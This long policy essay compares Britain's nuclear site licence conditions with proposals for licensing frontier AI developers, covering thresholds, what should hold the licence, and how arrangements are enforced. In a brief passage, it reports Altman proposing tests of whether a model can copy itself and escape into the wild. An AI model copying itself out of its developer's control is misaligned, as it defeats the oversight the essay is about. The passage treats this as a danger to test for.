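# Nuclear site licensing as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

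## Nuclear site licences and why they are proposed for AI

A company in Great Britain needs a nuclear site licence before it may install or operate a nuclear reactor, or certain other kinds of nuclear plant, on a particular piece of land. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public body set up under the Energy Act 2013, grants and enforces the licences. Since 2023 several people, including the head of OpenAI, have proposed that governments also license the developers of the most capable AI systems. Supporters and critics both cite nuclear regulation as a precedent, but mostly in general terms. The British licence allows a closer comparison because its standard conditions fit into a 24-page booklet and can be examined one at a time.

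### What the licence is

Section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* bans anyone from using a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor unless a licence for that site is in force. The ban also covers other installations that the government prescribes by regulation, such as plants that make fuel from enriched uranium or that process spent fuel. It does not cover fusion plants or reactors inside ships and other means of transport. Anyone who breaks the ban in England and Wales faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

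Only a body corporate can hold a licence, and licences are not transferable. If a site changes hands, ONR grants the new owner a new licence and revokes the old one. A licence has no end date and can run from construction to final clean-up. ONR may revoke it at any time and the company may surrender it, but neither immediately ends the company's responsibility. ONR can still give the former licensee directions about radiation from whatever remains on the site.

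When ONR grants a licence, it must attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, during normal operation and in an emergency. It may add, vary or revoke conditions later without going back to Parliament. If a condition is breached, the licensee commits a criminal offence, and so does any person with duties on the site who committed the breach.

According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), licences typically carry 36 standard conditions, most of them goal-setting. A goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the method to the company, while a prescriptive rule specifies the method, test or number. A typical example of a goal-setting rule is Condition 10, which requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for training everyone on site whose work may affect safety. The condition does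 not specify a syllabus, minimum hours or an examination. The licensee must write its own arrangements and follow them.

This drafting reflects the principle that the licensee is responsible for safety. ONR examines, permits, forbids and prosecutes, but it does not design or run the plant, and under the conditions the licensee remains responsible even after ONR has agreed to a step.

ONR can grant a nuclear site licence well before building starts, once it is satisfied that the site is suitable and that the applicant has the organisation and arrangements to manage safety. The detailed safety report on the planned construction can come afterwards, but the company needs it to justify the first construction work that matters for nuclear safety, typically pouring the first structural concrete. The licence therefore puts the company under supervision, and the company needs separate permission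 later for the dangerous steps. Under this pattern, a regulator would license an AI developer before the model in question existed.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists the conditions in numerical order. The table below groups them by function, but this grouping has no legal standing, and several conditions could fit in more than one row.

| Function | Conditions | Typical duty |
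|---|---|---|
| Define the site and control what enters or leaves it | 1–5, 16 | Keep out unauthorised people; obtain consent before sending nuclear matter to most other places in the UK |
| Keep a competent organisation | 9, 10, 12, 13, 17, 26, 36 | Maintain enough money and staff; let only qualified people do safety work |
| Justify safety in writing | 14, 15 | Produce safety cases and review them periodically |
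| Control building, change and dismantling | 19–22, 35 | Divide the work into stages and document the safety of each proposal |
| Operate within limits | 23, 24, 27 | Keep every operation inside the limits that the safety case identifies |
| Test, maintain and shut down | 28–31 | Inspect plant on schedule; stop it when ONR so directs |
| Contain radiation and waste | 18, 32–34 | Prevent leaks and detect any that occur |
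| Record, report and prepare for emergencies | 6–8, 11, 25 | Investigate incidents; rehearse the emergency plan |

### The regulator's six instruments

The conditions let ONR act formally in six ways, all in writing. The handbook colour-codes these without defining them, but their meanings are clear enough from the conditions where they appear.

- A consent is permission to begin an activity or to pass from one stage of it to the next. Under condition 19, ONR can specify that a licensee may not start building new plant, or move on to the next stage of building, until it has consented.
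- An approval is formal acceptance of a document, which the licensee may not then alter without a further approval. Under condition 13, a licensee must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people to advise it, and cannot form one until ONR has approved the committee's terms of reference.
- A direction is an order. Under condition 31, ONR can direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process within a set period, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to start it again.
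- A specification fixes what a general duty covers in a particular case. Under condition 29, ONR can specify extra tests, after consulting the licensee, and the licensee must carry them out and hand over the results.
- A notification tells the licensee of a judgement or demand on which it must act. Under condition 12, if ONR notifies a licensee that someone appointed to control operations is unfit for that role, the licensee must make sure that the person stops acting in it.
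- An agreement relaxes a requirement. Under condition 23, ONR can agree to suspend for a time an approved operating rule, meaning one of the limits that the safety case sets on an operation.

Most of these powers take effect only when ONR chooses to use them. The conditions on construction, commissioning and modification contain the phrase "where ONR so specifies", and if ONR specifies nothing, the licensee proceeds under its own arrangements. ONR can therefore control two companies with identical conditions to very different degrees, depending on what it thinks of their plants. Condition 1 also allows ONR to revise or withdraw a consent, approval or direction it has already given.

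### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires licensees to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British law sets no single number for how safe a licensee must be. Instead, the company has to weigh the cost of each further precaution against the reduction in risk. If a cheap valve would remove a common cause of leaks, the operator must fit it, even if the plant already meets every written standard. If rebuilding the whole cooling system would remove only a little of the remaining risk, the operator can argue that the cost is out of proportion. The words "reasonably practicable" also appear in some of the licence conditions, such as condition 34, on preventing leaks of radioactive material.

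An open balance of this kind would be hard to enforce if each side asserted its own figures. ONR judges the matter against the law, approved codes of practice, its own technical guidance and whatever else it accepts as relevant good practice. A legislature could easily copy the phrase into an AI statute, but developing the codes and agreed good practice would take much longer. Without them, a regulator and a developer would have little common ground for deciding whether another safeguard was worth its cost.

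### Training, internal deployment and release

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Training is the computation in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and it produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) described how OpenAI developed and released its models at the time. The company trained them on public and licensed data and on material from human reviewers, then had people rate their answers to make them safer and more useful. After developing GPT-4, it spent more than six months testing and improving the system before releasing it to the public. It released models to progressively larger groups and kept changing them in response to what users did.

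Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before releasing it to the public, or without ever doing so. For example, staff might have the model write software or run experiments. A company can release a model by letting outsiders send requests to it on computers the company controls, or by publishing the weights so that other people can run it themselves. In 2023, OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful models within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

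A rule that covered only release would leave out training and internal deployment. The nuclear licence is attractive as a model partly because it begins early in a plant's life.

### How licensing entered the AI debate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee (transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild.

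Two later exchanges narrowed the proposal. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman replied that he did not want one for what existing models could do, but for AI as it approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the mental abilities of a human being. Senator Jon Ossoff asked what threshold the law should use. Altman said the amount of computing used to train a model would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source researchers would be exempt. In his written testimony, Altman was less specific, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold.

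Altman proposed an agency that would license AI development above a threshold and could revoke licences. He said much less about the duties of a company that held one, so his proposal does not amount to a site licence. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, came closer to nuclear practice on one point. He wanted developers to make a safety case to outside reviewers before they got a licence, though his model was the US Food and Drug Administration. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

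The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf took up the nuclear comparison that October in a *TIME* essay, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023). The essay named ONR and the duty of reasonable practicability, and accused AI companies of comparing AI's dangers to nuclear ones while resisting equally rigorous regulation. Khlaaf argues from the safety engineering principle that small failures compound into large ones. Nuclear regulators therefore examine every component of a plant, down to the software and the concrete, although none of these could cause a catastrophe alone. If today's AI systems are the foundations of a far more dangerous successor, as the companies suggest, then by the same principle they must be strictly assessed too. A company cannot consistently ask for a licensing regime for future models and call the existing ones too harmless to regulate.

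Yet Khlaaf rejected licensing. She argued that AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, with no unique component to which a general licence could apply. In her view, a scheme broad enough to cover them would hamper software as a whole and reserve basic building blocks for a privileged few. She wanted AI companies to adopt existing nuclear methods for assessing hardware, software and data in high-risk applications.

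Khlaaf's first argument is the stronger of the two, and it holds even for a reader who does not share her view that extinction risk was hypothetical. Her objection to licensing works against a general licence for AI software, but it is weaker against a licence for the few companies above a high threshold, which is closer to what Altman had described. Her two positions are also in some tension, at least in Britain, where the site licence is one of ONR's main ways of scrutinising components such as software and concrete. An AI regulator that wanted to scrutinise components without licensing would need some other legal power over the companies. Khlaaf could fairly answer that dangerous AI models, unlike reactors, are hard to recognise, so a licensing scheme would depend heavily on how well the threshold identified them.

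*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews academic writing that compares AI with nuclear technology. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server, the web and reference lists for English-language work. She included 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, discussed a nuclear case in enough depth, and made recommendations for AI. She sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

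The relatively new domestic category is the relevant one here. Writers in this category draw on nuclear power, along with aviation, medicines and finance. They want developers to set risk categories and acceptable thresholds in advance, and some would require developers to show that risks stay below those thresholds. Several call for a single outside regulator with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise to oversee development and testing as well as deployment. Others borrow from the reporting of accidents and near misses, or from nuclear liability law, which often channels damage claims to the plant's operator. Hatz finds this group "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks.

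That optimism should be discounted somewhat, because the review maps what scholars recommend without testing whether the recommendations would work, and its selection rules favour people who had already found a lesson worth drawing. Also, the agencies that Hatz names as blueprints, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, are American. There appears to be no published mapping of the 36 British conditions onto AI development, so the AI counterpart of any particular condition is an illustration, not a proposal that somebody has made and defended.

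### Power licensing and weapons control

Much of the discussion comparing AI with nuclear technology concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, rather than site licensing. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that Altman's May 2023 testimony also cited the IAEA as a precedent. The agency's inspection system, called safeguards, is meant to give confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material from declared uses into weapons. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that this was a poor model for AI, and Hatz found the same doubt across the literature. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies dominate the field, and governments do not share a view of the danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

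Safeguards inspectors check that plutonium is accounted for, whereas licensing inspectors assess whether a particular company can run a particular plant without hurting anyone. ONR's purposes include safeguards, but its site licences relate to nuclear safety. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has licensed sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield, where the licence is concerned with the safety of the work, regardless of the product's merits.

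Some familiar objections to the nuclear analogy are weaker against licensing than against treaties between states. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments only two, so states lack the monopoly over AI that would make control easy. This is a serious difficulty for a treaty but the normal situation for a licence, since only a body corporate can hold one. The objections about intangible software and rapid change still apply fully to licensing.

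### The case for the model and four suspected weak points

The best argument for copying the site licence is that it makes a company's own rules legally enforceable. A frontier developer understands its models better than any official does, and its methods change too quickly for a statute to list them. Prescriptive rules would soon be obsolete, while the company would be free to drop voluntary promises. Under a site licence, the company writes its own rules and a regulator enforces them, backed by criminal penalties. The regulator can freeze a document, hold up a stage of work or order a shutdown. It does not need to foresee every hazard, because it can specify new hold points as it learns and can vary the licence conditions themselves. Altman's testimony asked for a regime flexible enough to follow technical change, and site licensing is such a regime that already exists in law.

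Such general wording can apply to very different businesses. The standard conditions cover power stations, the Sellafield complex, a repository for low-level waste, submarine builders and GE Healthcare's site at Amersham. This shows that goal-setting conditions can fit many kinds of plant, but it is weaker evidence that they would fit a different kind of hazard. These sites all share the hazard of ionising radiation, which physicists understand well and can measure with instruments, while no comparable measurement exists for the dangers of an AI model.

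Four features of AI seem most likely to make the comparison fail. One is that models can be copied. Under condition 34, a nuclear licensee must keep radioactive material from escaping, and even a severe leak involves a finite amount of material. A thief who copies a set of weights leaves the original in place and can make any number of further copies, and ordering the developer to shut down would not affect them. Hatz, citing work by Sastry and colleagues, reports that the spread of a technology through released weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

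Continuous deployment also makes the nuclear model hard to apply to AI. ONR's consents depend on work that comes in distinct stages, so that it can review a step before the concrete sets or the reactor starts. Altman said OpenAI was "continuously updating" its models in response to users. A regulator would have to decide which of those updates counted as a new stage. Requiring consent for every update would stop the work, while requiring it for too few would let a dangerous change through as routine maintenance.

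The statute bans using a site without a licence, and several licence conditions depend on there being a fence, a plan of the buildings and control over the land. AI developers train and run models partly in data centres that belong to cloud providers, and the same model can run in many places at once. A licence could attach to the company, the model or the computers, but none of these options would cover everything.

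The last difficulty is that AI changes faster than reactors do. A reactor's safety case describes a machine whose behaviour follows from settled physics, and later discoveries seldom change it fundamentally. Altman conceded to Senator Ossoff that a threshold based on computing power would have to move as algorithms became more efficient, so even who needs a licence would change over time. A regulator that took a year to assess a safety case might also finish after the developer had replaced the model.

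## What would be licensed when there is no fixed site

A legislature that copied the nuclear site licence for AI would have to attach it to something other than a piece of land, and what it chose would largely determine who is held responsible when something goes wrong.

### What the site does in nuclear law

Three of the standard conditions concern the site itself. Condition 2 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handbook requires the licensee to mark the boundary with fences or other appropriate means, maintain them, and keep unauthorised people out. ONR can also direct the licensee to put up more fences inside the site.

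Under Condition 16, the licensee must also give ONR a plan showing the site boundary and every building or plant that might affect safety, with a schedule of the operations in each. If the licensee changes any of these, it must send an amended plan and schedule "forthwith". Inspectors can then see which buildings to visit and what operations to expect in each.

Condition 3, which controls property transactions, matters most for the comparison with AI. It exists so that the licensee "remains in overall control of the site". The licensee may not transfer its freehold or assign its lease without ONR's consent. Letting a building, sharing its use or granting a right of way can also count as property transactions. The licensee must classify each transaction by its importance for safety and its effect on control, and must document the reasons. ONR can require whole classes of transaction to wait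 for its consent, or hold up a single one. The condition excludes contractors who come onto the site solely to serve the licensee, presumably because they do not weaken its control.

As a result, one company is responsible for anything on the site that could affect safety. Its duties also protect people off the site, since condition 1 defines safety as the safety of people on or off the site.

A nuclear licensee controls the land and lets contractors in, but a developer that rents computing power is in the contractor's position. It uses a building that another company owns and may share among many customers, so it could not comply with condition 3 as written.

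### Four candidates and a test case

A licence for AI could attach to the company, the model, the training run or the data centre. A hypothetical case helps to compare these options. A British developer trains a model in three data centres rented from two landlords. It then sells access through an American cloud provider, whose computers run the model. One customer, a chemicals firm, uses the provider's service to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the firm's own data.

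The table shows who would be responsible for each activity if the licence attached to one unit and the law added nothing else. It is an illustration based on what each unit covers.

| Licensed unit | Training in rented data centres | Running on the American cloud | The customer's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Developer | Developer | Developer, for allowing it |
| Model | Developer | Developer, if the licence allows this use | Unclear: the result may count as a new model |
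| Training run | Developer | Nobody | Nobody, unless the fine-tuning is a large run itself |
| Computing site | Each landlord, for its own building | Cloud provider, if the regulator can reach it | Cloud provider, with the same proviso |

A licence for the training run alone would be like licensing the construction of a reactor but not its operation. The computing site is most like a nuclear site, but licensing it would put the duty on the wrong company. A landlord knows how many chips are in the building and how much electricity they draw, but may know very little about what the tenant's model can do. The main proposals therefore license more than one of these things, or choose one and add further duties.

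### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had 24 contributors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It discussed licences at two stages. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely for as long as it met a set of safety standards. The nearest precedent is medicine, where a company may sell a drug only after proper testing.

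One suggestion is to require a development licence as well as a deployment licence for models capable of large-scale harm, because a deployment licence alone might not be enough. Someone can steal a model before its release. Developers also use a model internally and give it to paid testers before releasing it, so development and deployment are not clearly separate. And a developer might never release a model, but instead sell intellectual property produced with it.

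A development licence might require a company to secure its models against theft, keep registers of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. The United States already requires permission this early in some other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

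The paper addresses what would be licensed only in a footnote, which says that a government could license "either the activity or the entity" at both stages. Some of the suggested duties fit a company, and others fit a particular activity. A company would keep an incident register, since it would gain little from starting a new one with every model, whereas a risk assessment before training applies to a particular run. A nuclear site licence covers both because ONR grants it to a company and its conditions apply to particular activities. An AI licence would probably need the same structure.

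Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and milder regulation looks inadequate. They warned that licensing could be excessive for the systems of 2023 and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute.

### Certifying the model

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes regulating individual models, under a scheme based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new type of aircraft before a manufacturer may produce and sell it. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The total number of these operations used to train a model is its training compute. No existing model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when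 Salvador wrote.

The developer would first apply for authorisation to train. In its application, it would describe the model, the training data and the planned deployment, predict the model's abilities at several points in training, and set out safety measures. If the agency authorised training, it would also name the data centres the developer could use. The agency could certify a data centre for one project, or clear it in advance for models up to a certain security level, depending on how capable an attacker the data centre could resist. If the trained model passed its tests, the agency would issue a "model deployment card" stating how the developer could deploy it, and any other deployment would be illegal.

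The scheme would thus regulate data centres through the terms of the model's permission. In the test case, the authorisation would list the three rented data centres, and the deployment card could set security requirements for the American provider's. The developer would be responsible for complying with both.

The chemicals firm is harder to classify. Salvador wants developers to test a model with the methods its users will have, so if customers can fine-tune it, testers should consider fine-tuning it too. This would address foreseeable alterations, but the scheme deliberately excludes systems and applications that others derive from the model, so the firm itself would have no duties under it.

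A developer could also obtain a certificate for one model and quietly deploy another, perhaps a modified version of the first. Salvador considers this one of the problems that need substantial further work before the scheme could succeed. A regulator can easily check whether two files of weights are identical, but proving which file produces the answers customers receive is much harder. Salvador mentions hardware checks and identification codes for models, but doubts whether the codes would be reliable against a company that wanted to cheat.

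### Licensing the run, the data centre and the application

The campaign group ControlAI would license several units at once. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies set up to study advanced AI, into independent regulators with three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for developers that want to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would need detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that posed an unacceptable one.
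- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application licence for developers that build on a licensed model. The regulator would approve an application automatically if it brought no significant increase in capabilities.

ControlAI's second threshold is very low. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a little over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so it could hardly train a covered model by itself. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports only on computing clusters a thousand times as powerful. The low threshold makes it harder to spread a run over unlicensed buildings, but a dozen data centres just below it could in theory still complete a 10²⁵ run together in about three months. The regulator would also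 have to license many buildings that no frontier developer will use.

In the test case, the developer, both landlords, the cloud provider and probably the chemicals firm would need licences, though the provider's might have to come from an American regulator. Licensing them all leaves few gaps, but it gives up the nuclear principle that one company stays in overall control. If the fine-tuned model helped someone make a poison, the developer could blame the customer's data, the customer could blame the original model, and both could say the cloud provider should have checked who was using it. The licences alone would not divide the liability between them, though a statute could.

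Automatic approval has a weakness too, because only testing the fine-tuned model can show whether fine-tuning has added significant capability. The regulator would have to run the test itself or accept the customer's word.

### Why training compute can mislead

Salvador and ControlAI both use training compute to decide which developers need permission, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as a first filter. Salvador notes that compute correlates strongly with risk, that outsiders can measure and verify it, and that developers can estimate it in advance. Advance estimates are especially important when developers need a licence before they build the model.

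In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Models of this kind improve when they have more computing time for each question, and a threshold based on training compute does not count that time.

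Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers used to spend about 99% of it on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. By 2025, industry observers put the share of later stages at 10 to 20%. Some of those stages use data that other models generate, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate it. The regulator would face similar questions about failed runs that restart from an earlier point and models that keep learning after release. It is also unclear whether a smaller model should be covered if a covered model helped invent its more efficient design. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each of these questions has many possible answers, and that a statute would have to settle them clearly while the methods kept changing.

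In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. More training compute therefore does not always mean a newer or more advanced model. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5, though one well below both would have covered both.

As computing gets cheaper, a low threshold covers more models that are behind the frontier, along with companies that the law was never meant to cover. Raising the threshold to keep up would exempt small models that have become dangerous because methods improved. Salvador illustrates how fast methods improve with the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (weights). By late 2023, a model with 7 billion outperformed it.

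A threshold based on dangerous capabilities, which Altman preferred, would track the danger more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if regulation begins only when a company discovers that its model is dangerous, the company has a reason not to look. The capabilities may also become known too late for a licence to train, because they are hardest to establish while the model is still being trained.

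### Licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. This would exclude start-ups and leave the regulator few companies to supervise, since they counted only five to ten American firms producing frontier systems when they wrote.

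Supporters' best argument for licensing the company rather than each model is that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems, or secretly abolish an internal check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a skilled autonomous agent without any secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a weaker one has that knowledge. A licence for the company would cover this combination, which separate licences for each model could miss.

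This approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. The regulator could ask the company to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, the company would give notice of any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a product.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take their precedents mainly from finance. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next. They mention the intensive supervision of nuclear plants as the strictest regime a company-based law could impose, but they don't recommend it.

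A revenue threshold could miss developers that spend billions on training before they sell anything, or that only use their models internally, though it may be simpler because companies already calculate revenue for their accounts. Research spending starts before the model exists, so it suits a licence that should be obtained before development. But it is easier to manipulate, because a company has some freedom in deciding what to call research. A group could also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already deals with such tricks, for example through the tests of common control in banking regulation, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. A threshold based only on computing spending would be narrower and probably easier to check against invoices.

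A threshold based on revenue or spending would miss a small company that had built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based regulation would be too narrow if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they have no good answer for that case.

Of the four units, the company still seems the best one to hold the licence. In the test case, the developer would be responsible for the training, for its choice of cloud provider and for the decision to offer fine-tuning. It would also have the strongest reason to control its suppliers and customers, although it could do so only by contract. Conditions 3 and 16 suggest how a licence might support that control. For example, the licence could require the developer to keep a list of its models, the data centres that may train or run them, and the outsiders who may alter the models. It could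 also require the developer to get the regulator's consent before signing any contract that weakened its control, such as one that let a cloud provider run the model without giving the developer a way to switch it off.

Such a schedule would be harder to maintain than a site plan because a cloud provider can move work from one data centre to another at short notice. The schedule would have to list where a model was allowed to run, and the regulator would need some other way to find out where it was actually running.

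### Split training and developers abroad

Salvador is not very worried about developers trying to hide a large training run, because only a few data centres can handle one and the cost makes it conspicuous. Cloud providers could also verify their customers, so that the regulator would notice if a developer split a run between two providers.

These checks work best when one government can question every provider. If two of the three data centres in the test case were abroad, the British landlord would see only part of the run. A company licence could still oblige the developer to declare the total, but the British regulator would have to trust the foreign share of the figure or ask other regulators to confirm it. Those regulators might count compute differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states with similar-looking thresholds could define training compute differently, so that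 the same model was covered in one state and exempt in another.

A country's choice between Anderljung and colleagues' two licences matters a great deal to foreign developers. A British development licence could hardly stop a Californian company from training a model in California. A deployment licence would affect that company as soon as it wanted British customers, because the regulator could shut it out of the market. But the regulator would then be judging a model whose training it had never supervised, losing the early oversight that makes the nuclear licence attractive.

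A licence for data centres would affect a foreign developer that rented computing in Britain, but not a British developer that rented it abroad. In the test case, British inspectors would have no automatic right to enter the American provider's buildings. The developer's licence could require it to secure a right of inspection in its contract with the provider, but the provider might refuse.

A developer that does not train, rent or sell in Britain would escape all of these licences. If it published its weights, people in Britain could still download and run the model. The government could then regulate who may possess or use such models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think such restrictions would seriously threaten personal liberty and doubt they would work without intensive international coordination.

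## Duties to write and follow adequate arrangements

If the developer holds the licence, the legislature still has to decide what the licence requires the developer to do. HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, a note written when the Health and Safety Executive attached the conditions to British nuclear site licences, explains that some conditions impose specific duties but most require the licensee to devise and implement adequate arrangements.

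### The three-step wording

In the Office for Nuclear Regulation handbook, 21 of the 36 conditions contain the same three steps, with small variations. Condition 11, on emergencies, is a clear example.

1. The licensee must "make and implement adequate arrangements" for dealing with any accident or emergency on the site and its effects. A company with no plan breaks this duty. So does a company with a feeble plan, or one with a good plan that nobody follows.
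2. The licensee must submit for approval whichever parts of the arrangements ONR specifies, if any.
3. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee may not alter it until ONR has approved the alteration. This approval lock applies to improvements as well as to relaxations. ONR can approve a proposed change in whole or in part.

Condition 11 also requires the licensee to consult any outside body whose help the plan depends on, instruct the staff who have duties under it, and rehearse it. ONR may specify how often to rehearse, and if it doesn't, the licensee decides.

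Condition 17 applies the same steps to how the company is run. The licensee must have management systems that "give due priority to safety", including quality management arrangements for everything that may affect safety. ONR can require its approval for changes to parts of these systems and ask for copies of the quality records. This condition supports the others, because a company's management systems largely determine whether staff follow its procedures when doing so is inconvenient. For an AI developer, the counterpart might cover who can authorise a release and what happens when the safety team objects, so that a product manager cannot waive a testing procedure just before a launch.

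### How a company's own procedure becomes enforceable

Suppose a licensee's arrangements require two qualified people to check a valve before each start-up. Although no statute mentions the valve, the licensee has a legal duty to implement its arrangements, so it breaches its licence if operators routinely skip the check. Deleting the check might not help, because the remaining arrangements might no longer be adequate, and if ONR had approved that part of the arrangements, the deletion would itself be a breach.

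Other conditions make such failures easier to prove. Condition 6 requires the licensee to keep adequate records to show that it complies with every condition, and to preserve the documents for 30 years unless ONR approves another period. Under condition 24, staff must follow written instructions for every operation that may affect safety. An inspector can then compare the instructions with the records, and missing records may themselves be a breach.

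Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, a contravention is an offence whether or not anyone is hurt. The maximum penalty in Great Britain is two years in prison, a fine, or both. (The clause for England and Wales wrongly cites a subsection that only defines radioactive waste, apparently because of a drafting error.) Only individuals can be imprisoned, such as a shift manager who personally committed the contravention.

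Fines may be a weak deterrent for a large company. *Sellafield nuclear facility fined £332,000 over significant data security failings*, a report by the trade publication Teiss, describes a penalty for failings between 2019 and 2023. That case arose under separate security regulations, so it does not show what a court would impose for breaking a licence condition. Still, a fine of that size would be trivial for a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research. An AI licence that copied the nuclear wording would probably have to carry much larger fines or rely on personal liability and the regulator's power to stop work.

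### Three ways to write a safety duty

A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a prescriptive rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a goal-setting one. A third approach, management-based regulation, would require a haulage company to write and follow a plan for keeping its drivers at safe speeds. Scholars disagree about whether management-based regulation is distinct from goal-setting. ONR calls most of its conditions goal-setting, but many are management-based, since they require procedures as well as results.

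Prescriptive rules work when officials know which behaviour reduces the risk and sites are similar enough to share a rule. Goal-setting works when someone can measure the result early enough to act on it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that management-based regulation suits industries where companies differ and results are hard to monitor. It also requires companies that can plan and a regulator that can recognise a bad plan.

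Frontier AI fits the third description best. A regulator could set the goal that no model should contribute to a catastrophe, but it couldn't tell from a clean record whether a developer had been careful or lucky. It therefore has to judge what the developer does before any catastrophe happens.

A licence can combine all three approaches. Condition 13 is partly prescriptive, since it requires the licensee to send ONR a record of each nuclear safety committee meeting within 14 days. Condition 34, on leaks, sets a goal, and condition 17 regulates management.

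### Schuett and colleagues on principles and rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) examines how specific each duty on a frontier developer should be. It treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow them mechanically or exploit loopholes. Principles adapt better and leave companies free to develop new safety measures, but they are harder to enforce and can leave it unclear who is accountable.

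They propose eight questions. The first four set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do the companies' incentives match the public interest?

The other four help to decide whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should write the detail:

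- How much expertise and information does each have?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?
- How well do each body's own incentives fit the purpose of the rule?
- Can the higher body oversee the lower one?

Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices the British government had listed before its 2023 AI summit. They concluded that duties to report information should be fairly specific, because governments broadly know what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They placed security in the middle, because attacks peculiar to AI are poorly understood but national security experts know a great deal about protecting valuable secrets.

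Tests for dangerous capabilities ranked near the abstract end of the scale, even in voluntary standards. The methods were immature in 2024, and results depended heavily on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts or extra training to bring out everything a model can do. A developer's own staff usually know best how to elicit their model's capabilities. Responsible scaling policies, in which a company says what safeguards it will adopt at each level of capability and when it will pause, also ranked near the abstract end.

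They recommend that policymakers begin with broad duties, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and add specific rules where enough is known. Regulators and independent third parties should supervise developers closely, and governments should urgently build up the regulators' expertise. They also suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

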